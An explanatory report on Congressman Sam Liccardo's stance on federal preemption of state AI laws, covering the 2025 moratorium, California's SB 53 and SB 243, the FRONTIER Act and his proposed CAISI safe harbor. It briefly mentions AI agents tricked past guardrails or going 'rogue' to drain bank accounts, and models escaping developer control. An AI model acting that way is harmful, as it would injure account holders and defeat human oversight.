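# Sam Liccardo on federal preemption of state AI laws and the proposed moratorium

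## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and Liccardo's record on it

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Silicon Valley, wants federal law to override state laws on artificial intelligence, but only once Congress has put federal safeguards in place. A spokesperson told San José Spotlight this in 2026, and most of his known detailed statements on the subject date from the same year. House Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. Liccardo voted twice against the whole bill but made no known statement about the moratorium itself.

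Liccardo, a former mayor of San José, entered Congress in January 2025. He replaced Anna Eshoo, a prominent voice for the technology industry in the House, after what Axios' *Q&A with Silicon Valley Rep. Sam Liccardo* (2025) called a highly contested race. The Almanac (2026), a local newspaper, described him as an assertive but moderate voice on AI legislation and reported that his district, California's 16th, includes the headquarters of Meta, Google and xAI. These companies are among the firms with the most to gain from a single national rule, and California has passed more AI laws than any other state.

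### Preemption and the budget bill

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress decides how far preemption goes. It can set a floor that states may exceed, as it does with the federal minimum wage, or a ceiling that they may not.

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without setting any federal rules for AI developers. California state legislators raised a constitutional objection in a letter of May 20, 2025, which they also sent to the state's congressional delegation (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, 2025). They cited *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) for the principle that Congress cannot direct states to refrain from legislating.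 In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because it gave orders to legislatures instead of regulating private conduct. Defenders of the moratorium could have replied that it gave AI companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, which would count as ordinary preemption. The provision failed before any court had to decide the question.

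The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill, which covers taxes, spending and debt, needs only a simple majority. However, the Byrd Rule limits provisions in such a bill that are extraneous to the budget, as Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) explained. House Republicans therefore needed to tie the moratorium to federal money. They argued that it was necessary to carry out a $500 million upgrade of the Commerce Department's computer and cybersecurity systems, which the same bill would fund.

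### From the House text to the 99–1 vote

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the measure. His committee approved its part of the budget bill, H.R. 1, by 30 votes to 24 on party lines in mid-May, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). The text, reproduced in a New York State Senate document, would have barred states and their subdivisions from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years from enactment. Legislatures could still have passed such laws, but states could not have enforced them until 2035. The news site IVN wrongly described the measure as a ban on passing them too.

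Late in the process, House Republicans added an exception for state and local laws to the extent that they impose criminal penalties. A state could then have prosecuted someone under an AI law, but it could not have sought the civil penalties and injunctions that regulators usually use against companies.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Two Republicans and every Democrat voted against it, according to the California State Association of Counties' *House Advances Partisan Reconciliation Package* (2025).

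The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, released its own version on June 5. It tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund for high-speed internet, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The change turned a flat ban into a condition on spending, which was easier to justify in a budget bill. It also started a dispute over how much money a state would risk by refusing the pause, because the program already held $42.45 billion, far more than the new appropriation. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* reported that senators narrowed the condition, but disagreement continued over whether states could still lose access to the larger sum.

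Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the provision. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within days and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted their amendment 99–1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. The rest of the bill passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214, and President Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

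The question was less settled than the lopsided vote made it appear. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributed the defeat to how the sponsors had shaped the proposal for reconciliation, and did not take it as proof that almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. Cruz promised to bring the idea back.

California had the most to lose from the moratorium, which by LAist's count would have affected more than 20 enacted laws and 30 pending bills there. One of the enacted laws requires health providers to disclose when they use AI to communicate with patients. The moratorium would also have applied to later legislation such as SB 53, the frontier-model statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) later cited a Stanford figure of 42 California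 AI laws in a decade, though such totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law.

### The arguments over a pause

Doris Matsui, a Democrat from Sacramento, led a group of California colleagues in writing to Senate leaders on June 5. Their letter, in Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), repeatedly cites the absence of any "meaningful federal alternative". The lawmakers argued that without one, ten years of non-enforcement would leave people exposed as AI spread through health care, education, housing and transportation.

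They also criticized the provision as too broad, since "automated decision systems" could arguably cover any computer processing. The ban applied even to rules on governments' own purchases, so a state could not have set special safeguards for AI software in its public schools. They thought the exception for criminal penalties made the provision worse because it gave states a reason to write criminal statutes for problems that a civil fine or a contract claim would handle better.

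Matsui and her colleagues also argued that Congress learns from states' experience, which a freeze on enforcement would cut off. Their example was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against sharing intimate images without consent, which Congress wrote after five years of state efforts on the same problem. This argument is stronger than their claim that guardrails help innovation, which they supported by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. Many of those companies settled there before the state had much AI law, so their location is weak evidence of the laws' effect.

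The letter argued that the Byrd Rule should exclude the moratorium. It reasoned that the Supremacy Clause already prevents states from imposing obligations on the federal government, so no state AI law could obstruct an upgrade of the Commerce Department's computers, and the moratorium did nothing for the $500 million project that supposedly required it. This argument addressed the House text but not the Senate's broadband condition, which was published the same day. On June 12, Matsui and three other Democrats led 27 lawmakers in a second letter, which called the condition coercive because it made states choose between internet access and protection from AI harms, and argued that it too broke the Byrd Rule. The text of the second letter is in *Matsui, McClain Delaney, Landsman, Carter Urge Senate Leadership to Strike Provision* (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025).

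Supporters of the pause argued that a patchwork of differing AI laws across the 50 states would burden companies. By mid-May, lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 draft AI bills in 2025, according to a count The Markup cited. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing that he found it very hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation. It also reported supporters' argument that the burden would hold American firms back against China.

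After the Senate vote, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, brought a different complaint to Congress. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he objected that states cannot serve as laboratories when one or two large ones effectively set the rules for everybody, because companies operating nationally must meet the most aggressive standard. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's worry about 50 incompatible standards, since firms that build to the strictest state's rules face mainly one demanding standard. The complaint then becomes that Californians write that standard for people who cannot vote in California.

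Both complaints are better arguments for a single national standard than for ten years without one. The California legislators who wrote to Congress in May agreed that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable and asked for targeted federal rules. Blackburn doubted that Congress would pass them. She said on the Senate floor that Congress had "proven that it cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws. If she was right, a moratorium would relieve companies immediately but leave the public waiting for federal rules that might never come.

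### Liccardo's votes and statements in 2025

Liccardo voted against H.R. 1 in both May and July. The evidence for his May vote is that CSAC and the Office of Rep. Rivas both reported that all House Democrats opposed the bill. In his statement on the July vote, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Votes "Hell No" on the One Big, Ugly Bill* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2025), he objected to cuts in health care, food assistance and education, and to $3.9 trillion in additional debt. He did not mention AI, but the Senate had already removed the moratorium two days before the vote.

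Neither vote shows much about his view of state AI laws. The House bill was 1,116 pages long, and the moratorium took up two sentences of it, according to IVN. Democrats had the same reasons to reject the rest of the bill whether they wanted one national AI standard or preferred state regulation. Votes for the bill were just as ambiguous. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it in May and said in June that she regretted supporting the moratorium, which she thought violated states' rights.

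Liccardo's known press releases, articles and interviews from 2025 contain no direct statement on the moratorium, though he may have addressed it in a social media post or at a hearing. When the Senate struck the provision, San José Spotlight's *California lawmakers celebrate AI moratorium stripped from bill* included reactions from two California members of the House, Ami Bera and Luz Rivas, but none from Liccardo, the city's former mayor. Rivas, who in May had introduced an amendment to remove the moratorium, wanted Congress to learn from the states. Bera welcomed the Senate vote but also said the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 different AI laws". A Democrat could hold both opinions, so Liccardo's later support for preemption does not show that he favored the moratorium.

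His published work that July dealt with technology policy but did not address state AI laws. Two weeks after the Senate vote, Liccardo relayed executives' complaints about red tape and "regulation by litigation" in a newspaper article, *Democrats need an innovation agenda to win back Silicon Valley tech leaders* (2025), and conceded that critics of the Biden administration "weren't wrong". He proposed an agenda covering research, taxes, immigration, worker training and antitrust.

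Liccardo chaired the working group that produced the *Innovation Agenda* of the New Democrat Coalition, an organization of centrist House Democrats. The agenda called for "uniform federal standards" to protect privacy and consumer safety in AI. The word "uniform" suggests that states could not set stricter rules, since a federal minimum would leave them free to differ. But the document mentions neither preemption nor the moratorium, and a coalition platform is weak evidence of one member's opinion.

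Liccardo came closest to the subject in a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He told Axios in late July that he had brought first-term Republicans and Democrats together for it. According to Axios, the group discussed flexible regulation, with incentives to follow best practices and "a preemptive federal standard". This is the reporter's summary of a group discussion, so it shows that preemption came up but not what Liccardo said about it. In the interview itself, he complained, much as Blackburn had, that Congress had failed to act, noting that the country had waited about three decades for further privacy policy. He wanted Congress to move faster, perhaps by creating an agency flexible enough to respond to new technology.

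Whether he signed the two June letters is unconfirmed. Matsui's press release on the first letter does not name the California colleagues who joined her, and the release on the second names only the letter's four leaders.

### The revival and the December order

The moratorium idea returned in November 2025. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, as quoted by WLF (2026), a legal foundation. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, according to MeriTalk. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so it attracts unrelated additions. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Semafor he was working to keep the moratorium out (*Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI*, 2025).

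Matsui organized another letter, dated November 26, and this time the signatures are public. The text released by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) lists about 80 names, and Liccardo's is not among them. Ro Khanna and Kevin Mullin, who also represent parts of the Bay Area, signed it, as did Bera. The letter opposed both the defense-bill plan and a reported executive order. It repeated the objection to blocking state laws without putting federal protections in place, and cited SB 53 as a sensible state law that could later fit into a national framework.

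The absence of Liccardo's name is suggestive at most. Ted Lieu, a Los Angeles Democrat, signed the letter and said a week later that he was not opposed to preemption, provided Congress set a reasonable standard first. State law "can't simply be replaced with nothing," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). Liccardo's later position is close to Lieu's, so he could have signed without contradicting it. But most House Democrats did not sign, including Zoe Lofgren, another San José-area member, who attacked the executive order when it was issued. Yvette Clarke of New York led 43 colleagues in another letter on December 3. Whether Liccardo signed that one is also unconfirmed.

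In early December, Scalise gave up on adding the measure to the defense bill, saying the bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that Republican leaders were looking for another, PYMNTS reported. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11. According to Jungwirth and Ceja Cardenas's *Federal Executive Order on State Artificial Intelligence Lawmaking* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy, makes certain federal funds conditional on states not enforcing such laws, and tells presidential advisers to draft a national framework for Congress. The order thus put pressure on states before any federal rules were in place. A month later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, could give a House subcommittee few details of the promised framework, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back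 on national AI framework specifics* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing AI rules by June 2026 despite the order.

Lofgren called the order unlawful on the day Trump signed it and urged Congress to debate a federal standard, in *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). No comparable statement by Liccardo from that month is known. His criticism appeared on May 22, 2026, in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026), a *Washington Post* article about the administration's changes of course on AI. He complained that the administration had first proposed to penalize states with AI safety regulations "without any federal substitute". He did not name the order, but its funding conditions fit the description.

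Liccardo objected to the lack of a substitute for state law rather than to displacing state law as such. In the same article, he announced a bill that would shield the developers of the safest models from state liability. He had presented his plan, first floated that March, as an alternative to Trump's order, but San José Spotlight called it "somewhat in line" with the order. The moratorium had the same gap he criticized in 2026, but he raised the point almost eleven months after the Senate voted the moratorium down.

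## A federal standard on conditions, weighed against California's laws

In the spring of 2026, a spokesperson for Liccardo told San José Spotlight that he wants federal rules for "transparency, child safety and agentic risk management as a precondition to federal preemption". He prefers such a framework to what the spokesperson called 50 "conflicting and disjointed" state schemes. The article appeared no later than April 19, when Hoodline's *San Jose Rep Caught In Crossfire Over AI Super PAC Cash* (2026) covered the same story. The spokesperson's statement remains the most specific known account of Liccardo's terms, though it came in response to questions about a political endorsement.

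The statement supports a single national rule but opposes displacing state law before that rule exists. People often hold only one of these positions. The moratorium's sponsors wanted to clear away state rules first, while many state legislators welcome federal rules as long as states can add to them. The spokesperson did not say how strict the federal rules must be, or whether they could displace state laws on subjects they do not cover. Most of the dispute over preemption in 2026 concerned those two questions.

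The spokesperson did not define the conditions either, but their meaning is fairly clear from the wider debate. Transparency rules make developers publish how they test their models and handle the dangers they find. Child safety provisions in recent AI legislation mostly concern chatbots that talk with minors. Agentic risk management concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money or running software with little supervision. In his May 2026 article, Liccardo gave the example of an agent emptying millions of bank accounts. He thought a criminal could trick a model into doing this despite its guardrails, and that a "rogue" agent could also cause harm by itself.

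### What the 2025 agenda contained

Two of the conditions go back to the New Democrat Coalition's innovation agenda of July 2025. Liccardo led the work with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Brittany Pettersen of Colorado, according to the coalition's *New Dems Release Innovation Agenda to Unleash American Potential* (2025). The coalition advised Congress against licensing AI developers or strictly regulating how they build models. It wanted Congress to define undesirable outcomes and then regulate step by step, beginning with standards for transparency and testing. It favored penalties for harmful uses such as fraud, with case-by-case exceptions for models that are dangerous in themselves. In a separate passage, it asked for a consumer privacy law and "sensible federal protections for child safety online".

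The agenda does not mention AI agents or specify whether state laws should stay in force until the "uniform federal standards" it called for were ready. Both points date from 2026. At the agenda's launch, Liccardo instead criticized Trump's policies on immigration, tariffs and research, calling his "the most anti-innovation administration in American history," according to Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025).

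### SB 53 and the transparency condition

California already has the kind of law that the transparency condition describes. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the most expensive models reach. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. MultiState (2025) summarized the law's definition of such a risk as an incident that injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

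All frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large category.

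*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, reports that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a developer can comply with the resulting law by publishing a document that covers every required heading but reveals very little. His example is xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. California has no realistic way to make the company match the detail its competitors provide.

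Liccardo reaches a similar verdict for a different reason. In the May article he described federal equivalents of California's frontier rules as "good first steps", but added that "those modest regulations should not make us sleep much better". Bullock complains that companies may disclose too little, while Liccardo doubts that even full disclosure would help much, because tests of AI models are unreliable. Liccardo also slightly overstated California's rules by listing independent evaluations among the requirements. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to hire any.

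This verdict makes the transparency condition look fairly easy to satisfy. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law and barred states from going further, it would meet the condition with rules that Liccardo considers insufficient. Beyond those rules, he wants a safe harbor from state liability for developers that match the industry's best safety practice, but his office did not list that among the preconditions.

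### Chatbots and children

SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, is an example of a child-safety rule. It covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also maintain a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users to crisis services.

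The operator has further duties when it knows that a user is a minor. The chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law firm Pillsbury explained that California enforces its recent AI laws through both agency oversight and private suits like these.

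Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned certain kinds of companion chatbots for minors. He thought it "imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems". Nine days after he signed SB 243, supporters of the stricter approach submitted a ballot initiative that drew on AB 1064, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

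Liccardo's office has not said which of these approaches a federal law should follow, and the choice would matter more in Congress than it did in Sacramento. A federal ceiling set at the level of SB 243 would fit the term "child safety" but end California's debate over whether to go further. A federal floor would let that debate continue, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the problem Liccardo wants to solve.

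### What state law does about agents

California has no general statute on managing the risks of AI agents. The closest is SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk covers a frontier model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition also covers a model that escapes its developer's control. Liccardo's example of the emptied bank accounts would fall under the law if the agent stole more than $1 billion in a single incident, but not if it emptied one family's account.

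For smaller harms, the state relies on liability after the harm occurs. Another 2025 law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. This keeps a person or company answerable, but it does not require anyone to test an agent or limit what it can do.

By September 1, 2026, the legislature had sent Newsom more than 20 further AI bills, many of them meant to keep people legally responsible for consequential decisions, according to Miller's *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (2026). One would stop employers from firing or disciplining a worker based solely on an AI system's judgment, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. It would also require a human to review and corroborate any such decision shaped mainly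 by an automated system. These bills regulate the employer or hospital using the system more than the company that built it.

Liccardo's conditions would thus require more new federal law on agents than on any other subject, while putting the least existing state law at risk. He is also more doubtful that fixed rules can work for agents than for any other subject.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

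On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that seriously tested these conditions, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI.

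In exchange, the draft offered far more federal regulation than the moratorium had. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as SB 53 requires, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also have had to hire independent auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The auditors would have checked twice a year whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, whose powers would also have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

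Trahan's staff acknowledged that the draft would displace AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content. They said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

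The draft was stronger on transparency than the California law it would have replaced. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, mainly because it allowed the Commerce Department to write detailed rules. The department could have set a minimum quality for safety documents, which would have addressed xAI's thin framework. He also valued the chance to build expertise in the federal government before a crisis required it. But he doubted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would make the work a priority, and he thought the penalties for ignoring an auditor's advice were unclear.

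The draft differed from Liccardo's conditions on child safety. Bullock noted that it contained no child-safety rules and argued that it might still have preempted some state ones. His argument depends on the phrase "specifically regulating". Courts have often considered what a state law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses displaced a California ban on selling certain meat, because the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Similarly, a state law on chatbots might address only their operators, but if a company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as regulating development.

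Much of SB 243 would probably have survived that test, since an operator can add a break reminder or a crisis hotline without changing the model. The duty to prevent harmful content is more vulnerable to preemption, although operators can meet part of it with filters outside the model. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it preserved the ability of "states and parents to protect children", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The wording allowed both readings, so clearer drafting would have helped. Bullock concluded that the bill would do more harm than good as written, and suggested "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules only on subjects where it supplies federal ones.

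Advocacy groups were harsher. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state AI law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". NetChoice, a technology industry group, broadly supported the effort but objected to auditing requirements it called aggressive.

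Liccardo had apparently been unwilling to support the preemption terms while the sponsors were still negotiating. On the day of the release, Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) reported in Politico's *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* that he and Ted Lieu had "previously balked" at them. They described Liccardo as one of the moderate Democrats eager for a bipartisan deal. The article does not quote him or explain his reluctance. The missing child-safety rules are a plausible explanation given his office's statement, but the length of the preemption was also a major sticking point in the talks. The report does show that his conditions had some practical force, because he did not accept every federal framework that included preemption.

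### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. The bill keeps preemption but narrows it to three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and safety incident reporting. It expressly allows states to protect minors from AI, regulate the use of AI systems, and set rules for their own purchases. SB 243 would be much safer from preemption under this text than under the June draft, but SB 53's central duties would not.

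Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no three-year limit or other end date, so states would lose less authority but could lose it permanently. It forbids them to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. A court could read "new" as sparing existing laws like SB 53. That reading would leave companies with much of the patchwork that the bill is supposed to remove, and the sponsors' stated aim of a uniform national standard makes it less likely.

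If the bill does displace SB 53, the federal rules would leave two gaps. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their first federal safety frameworks, but Section 9 contains no matching delay for preemption. The bill also uses different criteria from California's to decide which companies must publish a framework. It covers a developer only if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with high revenue and a smaller AI budget could therefore be required to publish a framework under California law today but not under the bill. Both gaps are narrow, and Congress could close them with a few words, but a "precondition" should rule them out.

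In other respects the bill goes well beyond SB 53. Licensed outside organizations would regularly assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary could temporarily suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and thefts by unsupervised models, so it covers dangerous agents at the same high threshold as California's law.

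Whether the bill would satisfy Liccardo depends on how literally one takes his office's statement. The bill supplies federal transparency rules and some rules for agents, but it leaves child safety to the states, which fails a condition if the statement is read strictly. But because the states' child-safety laws would remain in force, children would not lose protection while Congress deliberated, so the bill largely meets the condition's purpose. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) cautiously welcomed the revision.

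*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists six sponsors, and Liccardo is not among them. He has no known public statement on the June draft or the FRONTIER Act. He had announced a competing bill in May, which may be why he did not sponsor this one.

### Lieu and Bera

Lieu, another California Democrat, holds similar views and also wants a federal standard to come first, but the bill he sponsored in May 2026 leaves preemption out. It targets deepfakes and protects whistleblowers, using proposals that already had support in both parties, according to CNBC (2026). "It is not designed to be controversial," he said. Liccardo's plan, by contrast, ties safety standards to preemption, because the prospect of escaping state liability would induce companies to make their models safer.

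Ami Bera also dislikes a patchwork of state laws, yet he and Lieu signed the November 2025 letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025) describing SB 53 as "a common-sense framework" that protects the public without slowing innovation. Liccardo called California's rules "modest". The two descriptions are compatible, but they lead to different federal laws. Members who think SB 53 works have reason to copy it and perhaps to let states build on it, while Liccardo regards it as a starting point that Congress should go beyond.

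### The Leading the Future endorsement

The spokesperson was responding to a dispute over who was supporting Liccardo's campaign. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It wants the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate AI. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. By the spring of 2026 it claimed to have raised $140 million, and it had endorsed members of both parties, including Liccardo.

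A coalition of child-safety and technology watchdog groups, including Common Cause, the Tech Oversight Project and Oakland Privacy, wrote to Liccardo and several other lawmakers asking them to reject the endorsement. The groups argued that preemption would "strip away safeguards for children, creators, and consumers" and concentrate authority in Trump's hands. They also raised the question of what would happen to state laws such as Colorado's 2024 statute against AI discrimination, which Colorado has since replaced with a milder law. Tracy Rosenberg, Oakland Privacy's director, told San José Spotlight that the industry's push for consistency was largely a push for deregulation, and warned against "the most relaxed possible federal standard".

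Liccardo did not respond when the newspaper asked whether he would reject the endorsement. His office said it did not expect him to receive money from the group. This was a weak assurance, since a super PAC cannot legally donate to his campaign and would normally help him by buying its own advertisements. Campaign finance records showed that neither Liccardo nor the Liccardo Victory Fund, which the newspaper described as an independent PAC supporting him, had taken money from Leading the Future.

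Ro Khanna, who represents a neighboring district and whom the group had not endorsed, defended Liccardo as "principled, independent, thoughtful" and said he had led on AI safety. Khanna blamed the campaign finance system instead and pointed to his own bill to ban super PACs.

Leading the Future's endorsement is weak evidence that Liccardo shares all of the group's aims. It shows that the group expected him to be useful, which is unsurprising for a Democrat who prefers one national rule. He reportedly refused to back the preemption terms of the June draft, which suggests that the group could not count on his vote for every version. Rosenberg's warning about the content of the federal standard is harder to answer, because Liccardo's office has named the subjects the standard must cover but has not said how much protection it must give.

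## Liccardo's proposal that developers earn preemption

Liccardo's plan would have a federal office determine which developers handle a given risk best and use their practice as the industry standard, rather than write a required level of safety into law. A model that met the standard would gain a safe harbor, shielding its developer from liability under state law for that kind of risk. Developers would have to earn preemption for each model, whereas the moratorium would have given it to all of them without requiring anything in return.

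### From an expert body to a Commerce Department office

On January 28, 2026, Liccardo told an audience at Stanford University that he planned to introduce an AI regulation bill in two weeks, according to The Stanford Daily's *Rep. Sam Liccardo advocates AI regulation, clean energy* (2026). He admitted that he was only a freshman in Congress but said "nobody else will do it".

By mid-March Liccardo was circulating a draft. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, a Washington Post newsletter for professionals, reported that he considered Congress incapable of meaningfully regulating AI. He wanted it to delegate the work to an independent body of experts, with both parties involved in appointing them. The experts would start with financial services, the subject of a House committee he sits on, and help set standards for AI in housing, insurance and banking. Courts could consult the standards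 when deciding whether a company had been negligent. Companies that showed they had met the experts' best practices could earn preemption from state AI laws.

Liccardo based his low opinion of Congress on its slowness to change Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from most liability for what their users post. Lawmakers have talked about changing it for decades. At that rate, he joked to Guggenheim, Congress would get around to AI "in the next couple decades". But Section 230 is a safe harbor, and its history is a reason to be cautious about creating another. If the new liability shield were badly written, experts could not fix it, even though they could raise the safety standard without waiting for Congress.

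In his *Washington Post* article of May 22, Liccardo instead proposed giving the task to CAISI, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The plan now covered the developers of frontier models rather than financial companies that use AI. Banks, drug makers and mutual fund managers would stay under their existing regulators, he wrote, "regardless of what tools they use". He no longer mentioned courts consulting the standards. He did not explain why he had replaced an independent body with an office of the executive branch. One plausible reason is that CAISI already exists and could start sooner.

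"I am introducing a bill," Liccardo wrote in May, but there is no sign that he had done so by early August. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on August 3, lists him as a sponsor of only one bill, the Spot the Fakes Act, which would require labels on AI-generated content. Steptoe, a law firm, covers only selected bills, so the tracker may have omitted his preemption bill. Between mid-June and mid-July, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo announced a bill on training workers for an economy with more AI, but none on CAISI. The preemption bill has no known number, text or cosponsors. The plan's details therefore come from a short newspaper article, which leaves several important terms undefined.

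### How the referee would work

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop. Its appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have authorized more than six times as much and let CAISI pay technical experts above normal government salaries. Liccardo did not say what budget CAISI would need to judge frontier models in several risk categories and keep its judgments current.

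He wanted CAISI to act as a referee rather than a regulator. In his definition, a regulator writes safety rules in advance and keeps products that fail them off the market. The Trump administration had recently suggested a similar scheme to vet models and block the release of unsafe ones, but then backed away from it. A referee examines products already in competition and determines which are safest, and the practices of the safest become the standard for the others. A developer that fell short could apparently go on selling its model, but state law would still apply to it. Liccardo wrote that a referee hands out a "benefit or sanction", but he described only the benefit.

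CAISI would define the industry's best practice in a category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and then identify the frontier models that meet or exceed it. Those models would gain the safe harbor in that category only. CAISI would raise the standard as developers improved their methods.

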